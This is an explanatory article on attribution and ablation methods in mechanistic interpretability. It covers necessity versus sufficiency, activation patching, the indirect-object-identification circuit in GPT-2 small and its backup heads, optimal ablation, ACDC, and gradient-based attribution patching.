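# Attribution scores for finding the parts of a neural network that are necessary on a particular input

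## What it means for part of a network to be necessary on one input

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how that calculation produces its output. One of the field's standard tools is the attribution score, which measures how much one part of a network contributes to the output on a given input. Researchers compute these scores for thousands or even millions of parts and present the high-scoring parts as the explanation of what the network did.

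The scores are based on the idea that a part matters if removing it changes the output. This idea works often enough to be useful, but whether the output changes can depend on which other parts are also missing. When it does, the question of whether the part is necessary has no single answer.

### Inside a language model

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives the probabilities. The transformer computes the logits using weights, which are set during training and are the same for every input. The intermediate results of this computation are called activations, and they depend on the input.

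Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small transformer with about 67 million weights, four layers and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. At each position in the text it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer begins with six attention heads, which carry information between positions. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies information from the relevant ones into the current position's stream. Next, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of those through a nonlinear function and reduces the result back to 768. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the neurons. After the fourth layer, the model computes its logits from the residual stream. Larger transformers have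 much the same structure.

Because the heads and MLP layers all add to the same stream, it makes sense to ask what the stream would hold without one of them. Later components use what earlier ones added, so removing a head in the first layer does more than subtract its own contribution. It also changes what the heads and MLP layers above it do, and the effect on the output includes all those changes.

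This flow of information forms a graph whose nodes are components. An edge from one component to another represents the part of the second's input that the first supplied. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of the nodes and edges that carries out a coherent computation. The paper uses neurons as nodes, while work on language models more often uses whole attention heads and MLP layers.

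The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when only one number inside the network is changed, very slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every weight and activation. This takes little compute, and many attribution scores rely on it. However, gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and removing a component is usually a large change.

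### Taking parts out and measuring the damage

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Activation patching, in the form most relevant here, replaces it with the component's activation on another input. A partial ablation multiplies the contribution by a mask between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it and 1 leaves it unchanged.

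The logit difference is one way to measure the damage from an ablation. One much-studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If it is 3, the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since e³ is about 20. The measure is deliberately narrow, so it doesn't change if an ablation raises both names' logits equally, or if it only makes "the" more likely than either name.

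Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and 0 when the probability is 1. The 67-million-parameter model averages 2.71 on text outside its training set, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15 for the correct token. Ablating a component can lower cross-entropy if the component was making the correct token less likely.

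KL divergence compares the intact model's probability distribution (p) with the ablated model's (q) by summing p × ln(p/q) over every token in the vocabulary. For example, if there are only two tokens, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the ablated model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero only when the distributions match, so any change from the intact model's distribution makes it positive, even one that corrects a mistake.

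All of these can grade a circuit as well as a single component. Ablate everything outside the circuit, see how much of the behaviour is left, and the result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

The score here is a logit difference. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the model with every component ablated has 0.5, and the circuit alone has 3.3, then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model's logit difference. The value can exceed 1 because some components push towards the wrong name. A circuit that leaves them out can reach a logit difference of 4.7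 and a faithfulness of 1.2, which makes it a worse copy of the model than a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.0.

### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary if removing it changes the output. A set of components is sufficient if it reproduces the output when everything else is ablated. Two sums small enough to do by hand show why these definitions can give different lists of parts.

In the first example, the output is y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 on this input. In the second, it is y = 5 + c − d, with c = d = 2. Each letter other than y is the contribution of one component, and removing a component sets its contribution to 0.

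| What remains | min(1, a + b) | 5 + c − d |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | 1 | 5 |
| Only the first (a or c) | 1 | 7 |
| Only the second (b or d) | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 |

Removing one term at a time from the first sum shows neither a nor b to be necessary, because the remaining term still brings the output to its ceiling of 1. Someone who deleted both terms because of these results would get an output of 0. Gradients also miss both terms, because a + b is 2, well above the ceiling, so small changes to either term don't affect the output. Either term alone is sufficient, so there are two smallest sufficient sets, and no measurement of this output on this input gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

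This sum is easy to build into a transformer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) does so in an appendix, using one layer with two attention heads that each write a 1 into the residual stream, followed by the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so the function equals min(1, x + y), which is a logical OR when x and y are each 0 or 1. None of the three circuit-finding methods in the paper recovered both heads.

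The second sum has the opposite problem. Removing c lowers the output from 5 to 3 and removing d raises it to 7, so both look necessary, each with an effect of size 2. Removing both leaves the output at 5, so by the plain test of sufficiency the circuit for this output needs neither of them. The faithfulness formula is undefined here because the full score and the fully ablated score are both 5, which makes the denominator zero.

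An account that leaves out c and d predicts the output perfectly on this input, but the network did compute both, and the account would predict the wrong output on an input where c is 2 and d is 0. Bushnaq and colleagues include both. Their standard, mechanistic faithfulness, requires every set that contains the important components to reproduce the output, whichever unimportant ones it also contains and in whatever fraction. With masks, the second output becomes 5 + 2 × (mask on c − mask on d), which equals 5 only when the two masks are equal. Removing or halving both components preserves the output, but masking them unequally changes it, so c and d both count as important.

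The stricter standard deals with cancellation but not redundancy. In the first sum, if a is declared important, b can take any mask without changing the output. The same is true with a and b swapped, so either choice meets the standard. Under partial ablation, half of each component is also enough, because the output stays at 1 as long as the two masks add up to at least 1. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows for such cases by grading importance with a score from 0 to 1, called causal importance.

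*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into three types: OR gates, where any one input is enough; AND gates, where every input is needed; and ADDER gates, where the inputs add up. Under these definitions, the smallest fully faithful circuit keeps all the AND and ADDER connections and any one connection from each OR gate, so it isn't unique if there is an OR gate.

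They then looked for the gates in GPT-2 small, a language model of about 117 million parameters, on the Mary-and-John task. For each component that receives connections of a given type, they removed one or two of those connections at random, 30 times, and recorded the change in KL divergence. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. For AND gates, removing one had about as much effect as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing two had much more effect than removing one. The OR result partly follows from the sorting method, which labels a connection OR when removing it alone fails to pick it out but restoring it in an otherwise altered run has an effect. Still, the connections that feed an OR gate almost all came from components with the same function, as would be expected if the redundancy were real.

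Chen and colleagues also test whether a circuit as a whole is necessary. They call a circuit complete if deleting all of it from the network destroys the behaviour. In the first sum, the circuit {a} is perfectly faithful but not at all complete, because b still produces the behaviour when a is deleted.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers of causation have debated cases like the first sum for decades. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference. If two events both happened, the second depends causally on the first if it would not have happened without the first. Single-component ablation tests for this dependence experimentally. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research adopted the definition without addressing its known problems, and illustrates the main one with a standard example. Suzy and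 Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by Lewis's definition the shattering depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Lewis knew of the difficulty and addressed one of its two forms, preemption, in which one cause acts first while a backup stands by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins, the second of whom holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would otherwise have fired. But it does depend on the bullet in mid-air, because the second assassin has stood down by then, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis counts any such chain of dependences as causation. He set aside symmetrical cases, such as two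 rocks landing together, in a footnote, explaining that "I lack firm naive opinions about them". He kept revising the theory for the rest of his life, and in *Causation as Influence* (2004) he grants that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when causes are redundant.

Transformers contain preemption. Researchers have found backup heads, attention heads that contribute little until another head is ablated and then take over its job. The takeover is usually partial, so ablating the first head alone still gives it a score, but one that understates its contribution. The backup's role shows up only once the first head has been ablated. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the symmetrical kind of redundancy in a large language model, and he thought that several causes of one effect would more often add up than be truly redundant. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found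 the following year are some evidence of symmetrical redundancy, but they don't settle the question, because the paper describes many of them as links between backup paths, which may be preemption again.

Mueller also warns that dependence does not always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but we wouldn't say that the boulder saved the hiker. This is close to the second sum, because the boulder and the ducking cancel, and removing the boulder removes both. Similarly, one component of a network can strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, even though ablating the first leaves the output unchanged. A method that scores components only by their effect on the output will leave out the first, and so won't explain where the second gets its input.

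### One input and many

Lewis meant his analysis for particular cases, not general claims. Philosophers still treat "this cigarette habit caused this cancer" (token causation) separately from "smoking causes cancer" (type causation). Attribution scores also come in both kinds, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose someone ablates three components separately on each of 100 prompts. Ablating the first changes the logit difference by 4 on two prompts and has no effect on the other 98, for an average of 0.08. Ablating the second changes it by 0.1 on every prompt, so the second component ranks higher, even though the first has an effect 40 times as large on those two prompts. Ablating the third raises the logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, so its average is zero. These averages are correct, but they describe the whole set of prompts and depend on which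 prompts are in it.

The gap is large in practice because networks use different parts for different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of their model into small pieces, 9,972 of which were used somewhere in the data. On average, only 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero at any given position in a text.

### The choices behind a score

Every method has to choose which units to score, and the two sums show that this choice can change the result. If c and d are neurons in the same MLP layer, they have effects of −2 and +2 when scored separately, but the layer has no effect when scored as a whole. If a and b are in the same layer instead, each neuron seems useless on its own, but the layer is indispensable. Scoring whole heads can also be too coarse, because two circuits may keep the same heads but differ in which head reads from which. Only a method that scores edges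 can distinguish such circuits.

The next choice is what to put in the removed component's place. Suppose c is 2 on this input and 1.5 on average. Zero ablation gives an effect of −2 and mean ablation gives −0.5. If c were 2 on every input, mean ablation would give an effect of 0. The mean can also be a value that never occurs. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where there are no activations. Copying a value from another input avoids most of these problems, but the other input then helps to define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the second prompt has a random name in place of the original, the test is whether the model can tell the right name from a random one, which is easier than producing the right name.

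*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that reasonable-looking variations in ablation method often give significantly different faithfulness scores for the same circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores at least rank circuits correctly. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, made by swapping parts in and out of known ones, and checked whether the circuit with the lower KL divergence also behaved better on new prompts. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the circuit with the lower KL divergence was the worse one in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Part of this difference arises because the study always measured behaviour with values from other prompts, which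 favours scores that do the same. That bias doesn't explain the 4.4%, though some of it will reflect the difference between matching a distribution and getting an answer right.

That difference is the choice of output measure, which alone can change whether a part counts as necessary. If all that matters in the second sum is whether y exceeds 4, then c is necessary, because y is 3 without it, but d is not, because y is 7 without it. Some researchers prefer KL divergence because it registers any change in the output distribution. Others prefer accuracy on the task because KL divergence also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the question.

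The last choice is the rule that turns scores into a circuit. For the first sum, keeping everything above a threshold gives an empty circuit, which outputs 0. For the second, keeping only the components that raise the output gives c without d, which outputs 7. A greedy search removes components one after another and restores any whose absence makes the output worse. It finds a working circuit for the first sum, but the circuit depends on where the search starts. If it tries a first, b survives, and if it tries b first, a survives. Other methods learn a mask over all the connections at once, and the circuit they find depends on the mask's starting values. Chen and colleagues ran one such method, Edge Pruning, from 30 random starts on the Mary-and-John task. Among circuits of about 1,000 connections, those found by removal alone differed from one another by about 90 more connections, on average,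 than those found by testing removal and restoration together.

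## Replacing activations one at a time: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

The task with Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

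The model can get the answer by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) carry out something like this rule. They settled on a circuit of 26 heads, which became a standard test case for methods of finding circuits.

### Swapping in a value from another prompt

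Zeroing a head removes everything it does, including work that has nothing to do with the two names. Activation patching is more selective because it compares two prompts that differ only in the detail of interest. The clean prompt here is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", in which neither Mary nor John appears twice, so the rule no longer picks one of them. The procedure has four steps:

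1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the value saved from the corrupted run. The model recomputes everything that depends on that head.
4. Record the new logit difference. The drop is the head's score.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0.1 on the corrupted prompt and 2.7 in the patched run. The head's score is 0.8, about 24% of the 3.4 gap between the two prompts. Scoring every head this way takes 144 patched runs. A head that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. For example, some heads may help establish that the next word should be a name, and this pair of prompts would not reveal them.

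We can also do the reverse swap by running the corrupted prompt, inserting one head's clean value and measuring how much of the logit difference returns. This finds different parts of the network. The table shows why, using two inputs that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Run | a AND b | a OR b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, with a corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
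| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with a restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting one part of a clean run finds parts that are jointly required but misses redundant ones, and restoring one part of a corrupted run does the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore searched in both directions to sort connections into gates, labelling a connection AND if only corruption found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. The two searches have to return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, the longer list contains ADDER connections that the shorter one lacks, and these get the wrong label.

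Most circuit-finding methods only corrupt activations, which makes sense if the goal is a small, faithful circuit, since such a circuit needs only one input to each OR gate. When Chen and colleagues combined corrupting activations with restoring them, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small were about as faithful as before, but deleting them did more damage to the model, so the combined search had found more of the redundant parts. In the name task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, as one would expect if each head supplies something the others lack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the three gate types don't cover every possibility. For example, an exclusive OR, which is on when exactly one input is on, fits none of them.

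Another weakness of restoration is that the parts it finds can be sufficient to repair the output without being the whole circuit. A late head's clean output already contains what earlier heads computed, so restoring it can bring back the right answer while every earlier head still has its corrupted value.

### Tracing the name back from the output

Patching a head also changes every later head that reads from it, so the patched head's score mixes direct and indirect effects. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate them. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced the head's output with its value on a prompt containing three unrelated names and froze the output of every other head at its original value. The change could then reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP layers.

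The same method can measure one head's direct effect on another. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones. To measure the effect on a later head's query, for example, Wang and colleagues patched the first head, froze the heads in between, and calculated the resulting query. They then put only that altered query into a new run and measured the logit difference.

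Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the output. Patching three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the number before the point is the layer, counting from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to the right name, with an average attention probability of 0.59, and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To check that the heads copy names in general, they applied each head's weights directly to the model's internal state at a name. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

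The next step back was to find what makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, and then what those heads depend on in turn. The full circuit has seven types of head:

| Type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
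| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

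The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in values from prompts that changed one and kept the other. Randomising the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position lowered it to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Position therefore matters more, which is hard to guess from the rule about crossing out the repeated name.

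If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, then repeating Mary's name should make the model choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the wrong name had the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition to pick the name, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

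The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which are a large part of the model. Wang and colleagues generally kept these layers intact, but when they knocked out all of them except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads account for how information about the names moves through the model, but they can't do the task without the MLP layers, whose role the study doesn't establish.

### The heads that take over

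Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, far less than expected given that these heads write the answer. Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching with the name movers removed and found that other heads were now writing the right name. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using an admittedly arbitrary cut-off of a 2% effect. Four of the eight behave much like name movers even when nothing is removed, while the other four are more varied. The negative heads also pushed against the right name less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to push towards it.

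This is why a head's individual score can understate its importance. Suppose a name mover adds 1.5 to the logit difference. When it is removed, backup heads add 1.0 more and the negative heads subtract 0.3 less. The logit difference falls by only 0.2, so the head's ablation score is 0.2 instead of 1.5. A method that keeps only high-scoring heads could easily discard both the name mover and its backups.

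Path patching would give the name mover its full 1.5, because the later heads are frozen and can't compensate. That score measures what the head did on this run, whereas 0.2 measures what the model loses without it. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spares.

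Redundancy also makes it harder to tell whether a circuit is correct. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. The simpler circuit therefore scores better on faithfulness, even though it leaves out half of the known heads.

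"Interpretability in the Wild" therefore added a test of completeness, which is stricter than the later version that deletes the whole circuit. The test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still perform similarly. The 13-head circuit fails when the set is the name movers, because the full model has backups and the circuit does not. The 26-head circuit passes when the set is random or is all the heads of one type. However, a greedy search for the most damaging sets found some that made the logit differences of the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and no one could identify what the heads had in common.

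Another test, minimality, checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. Because of the backups, the tester can remove other heads first, and a head passes if removing it matters after some set of prior removals. All 26 heads pass, but the threshold is low, at 1% of the original logit difference. With the name movers, the negative heads and backup head 9.0 all removed, the circuit's logit difference is 0.41, and restoring 9.0 raises it only to 0.45. The test also counts changes in either direction. Once the other two name movers are gone, removing 9.6 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so 9.6 passes even though the circuit does better without it.

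### What to put in a removed head's place

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for these tests. Replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results. They took the means over prompts with three different names, because means over the original prompts would have preserved the fact that some name is repeated, which is part of what the heads compute. They took a separate mean for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

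*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why the replacement value matters. Replacing an activation deletes information that later components need, and researchers want to measure the damage this causes. But the new value can also give later components misleading information. For example, it may indicate that a name from another prompt was the repeated one, or contradict what other heads supply. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and it makes a component look more important than it is.

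Their solution is to replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(model's output on x, output on x with the component set to a)

D measures the difference between two outputs, here as the KL divergence, and the average is over the prompts x in the task. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about a particular one. There is no formula for the constant, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They call the method optimal ablation and compare it with five alternatives on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the name task.

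| Replacement value | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of damage from this value (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt in the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with three different names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
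| Value from a matched prompt with three different names | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation does nine times as much damage as replacing the activation with the optimal constant. Both remove all the information the component carried about the prompt, so by Li and Janson's argument the extra damage is all spoofing. If so, roughly nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation score and two-thirds of a typical mean-ablation score would be artefacts.

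By definition, the optimal constant does less damage than any other fixed value, so the middle column isn't evidence that it measures importance correctly. The rank correlations are better evidence, because they show that the optimal constant ranks components in much the same order as a carefully matched prompt does. It also doesn't require anyone to design matched prompts. This agreement supports the optimal constant only if matched prompts are themselves a good standard, but most researchers recommend them where they can construct them.

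The choice of replacement value also affects how good a circuit looks. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under matched prompts and 88% lower than the best under random prompts. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the one Wang and colleagues built by hand had a KL divergence only 29% lower than theirs. With the other replacement values, even smaller circuits improved on the hand-built one by about 85%. Much of the hand-built circuit's apparent weakness may therefore have come from misleading replacement values in the heads outside it.

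### From patches to a circuit: ACDC

Wang and colleagues used their own judgement at every step of their search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates the patching. It scores connections rather than heads and works as follows:

1. Start with every connection in the model, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Take the components in order from the output back to the input.
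3. For each connection into a component, substitute its value on the corrupted prompt and measure the KL divergence from the full model's output.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the corrupted value in place permanently. Otherwise, restore the clean value and keep the connection in the circuit.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.200. The procedure removes a connection if corrupting it raises the divergence to 0.206, but keeps it if the divergence rises to 0.215. Earlier removals stay in place during each test, so if two paths are redundant, the procedure keeps one of them. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so a hundred removals that each add 0.006 raise the divergence by 0.6.

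The method is slow. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail, and each one needs its own patched run over the whole set of prompts. They must run in sequence because each run depends on earlier decisions, and changing the threshold means starting again. This slowness is the main reason for attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from gradients.

On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the name task, one run kept only heads that belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Over a range of thresholds, ACDC scored 0.869 at separating that circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.539 with zeros as replacement values, and to 0.589 when the search used the logit difference instead of KL divergence.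 These scores depend on the hand-built circuit being correct, which the completeness tests give some reason to doubt, but errors in that circuit would not easily explain drops this large.

ACDC also tends to miss the negative name movers. With the logit difference as the measure, the search never recovered them, because removing them raises the logit difference and so looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. ACDC also never reconsiders a connection once it has decided to keep or remove it. Li and Janson used a search that adjusts all the connections together and found a circuit of 385 connections for the name task. The smallest ACDC circuit that performed as well had about twice as many.

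Researchers still use ACDC despite the computation it requires. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits found by ACDC kept 79–99% of the original accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a gradient-based ranking kept only 2–15%. The comparison used the circuit sizes ACDC had arrived at, which may have favoured it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes causal interventions such as patching and ablation as the "gold standard" for locating behaviour inside a model.

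### Tracing several components together

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (ACL 2026), Yan, Wei and colleagues search directly for groups of components. They first patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences that test for gender stereotypes. The effect of patching two heads together was often larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so adding up single-head scores can give the wrong total for a group.

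Testing every group is impossible, since there are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 20 heads from 144. Instead, Yan and colleagues assign each component a number m between 0 and 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activation, at 1 it takes the value from the other prompt, and in between it gets a mixture. (This is the reverse of a mask.) Gradient descent then adjusts all these numbers together to minimise

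1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ × sum of m + λ₂ × sum of m(1 − m)

The first term is small when the group's joint effect is large. The second term grows with the number of patched components. The third is zero when every m is 0 or 1 and largest when they are all 0.5, so it discourages partly patched components. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ increase during the search, which stops once the number of components with m above 0.5 falls to the user's chosen size.

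In the main tests, the model reads a sentence such as "The technician told the customer that she", and the patched values come from the same sentence with "he". The effect is the proportional change in how likely an anti-stereotypical continuation is relative to a stereotypical one. On GPT-2 medium and one of the two stereotype datasets, patching the 40% of heads chosen by the new method had an effect of 0.233. Choosing the heads with the highest individual scores gave 0.205, and a greedy search that added one head at a time gave 0.237. The new method took 1.56 minutes, compared with 2.76 minutes for individual scores and 357 minutes for the greedy search.

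The method gets nearly all of the greedy search's result 229 times faster. Its advantage over individual scores is less consistent. On GPT-2 small, it was slower than using individual scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, the group it found had more than six times the effect in one test, but individual scores gave a better group in another.

Yan and colleagues did not test their method on the name task, so it is unclear whether it would find the name movers and their backups as a group. It looks for the right kind of group, one that does great damage when all its members are replaced, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee finding the best one. Each group is a set of parts that does not include the connections between them, and it is chosen for its average effect over a whole dataset. When the search can choose both heads and individual neurons, it picks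 almost only neurons, partly because there are so many more of them.

### The name circuit since 2022

GPT-2 small occasionally gets the name wrong, and a circuit that explains the model should get the same prompts wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 26-head circuit. With mean ablation, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.956, and it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. On the rest it gave the correct name, so it did the task better than the model.

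Optimal constants did not help: they gave a faithfulness of 0.906 and reproduced 10.0% of the errors. Values from matched prompts raised the share of errors reproduced to 40.6%, but faithfulness fell to 0.644 and the circuit also made mistakes on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model got right. An ACDC circuit with 402 connections reproduced 11.8% of the errors under mean ablation, even though ACDC is designed to match the model's whole output distribution, not just its correct answers.

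Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts among the heads that the circuit leaves out. They added 63 of these, each at a particular position in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With just two possible answers, anything that favours the repeated name will reproduce some errors, so they also tried adding either a constant bias towards that name or random heads, but neither worked as well. In one example, the restored heads, which hardly matter on average, changed where the name movers attended, and this changed the circuit's answer from "Sara" to "Courtney", the model's actual answer.

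In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt, without a corrupted prompt for comparison. They work back from the output. Wherever a head attends strongly to a token, they remove earlier components' contributions to that attention, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the circuit's connections.

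In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into distinct groups depending on the order of the names. The heads send each other different signals for "Mary and John" than for "John and Mary", so the model identifies the right name in different ways. Wang and colleagues used prompts with both orders, so the average scores behind the 26-head circuit combine at least two mechanisms.

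## Estimating patching scores with gradients, and when the estimates fail

ACDC needs a patched run for every connection it tests, and working with smaller components requires many more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, because each position in the text has its own copy of every neuron. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from three passes through the network. The estimates are close for many components but badly wrong for others, and researchers have proposed several ways to correct them.

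### One gradient for every component

Suppose an activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, and L is the output measure. A Taylor expansion gives the value of L after patching in terms of its behaviour near a:

L(a′) = L(a) + (a′ − a) × L′(a) + ½ × (a′ − a)² × L″(a) + …

Here L′ is the gradient and L″ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching ignores the curvature and everything after it, which leaves

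estimated change in L = (a′ − a) × L′(a)

A head's output is a list of numbers, so the method multiplies the change in each number by its gradient and adds the results. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, which are 2 and 1 on the clean prompt and 0.5 and 2 on the corrupted one, and their gradients are 0.4 and −0.3. The estimate is −1.5 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.3) = −0.9.

The method needs one forward pass on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass on the clean run to get all the gradients. Each component's score then takes only a few more multiplications. The gradient includes every path from a component to the output, so the score estimates the component's total effect, including effects through changes in later heads. Taking the gradients on the corrupted run instead estimates the effect of the reverse swap, which restores a clean activation.

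In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, Nanda estimates how much compute it saves on GPT-2 XL. That model has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and then patch individual positions only for the important ones.

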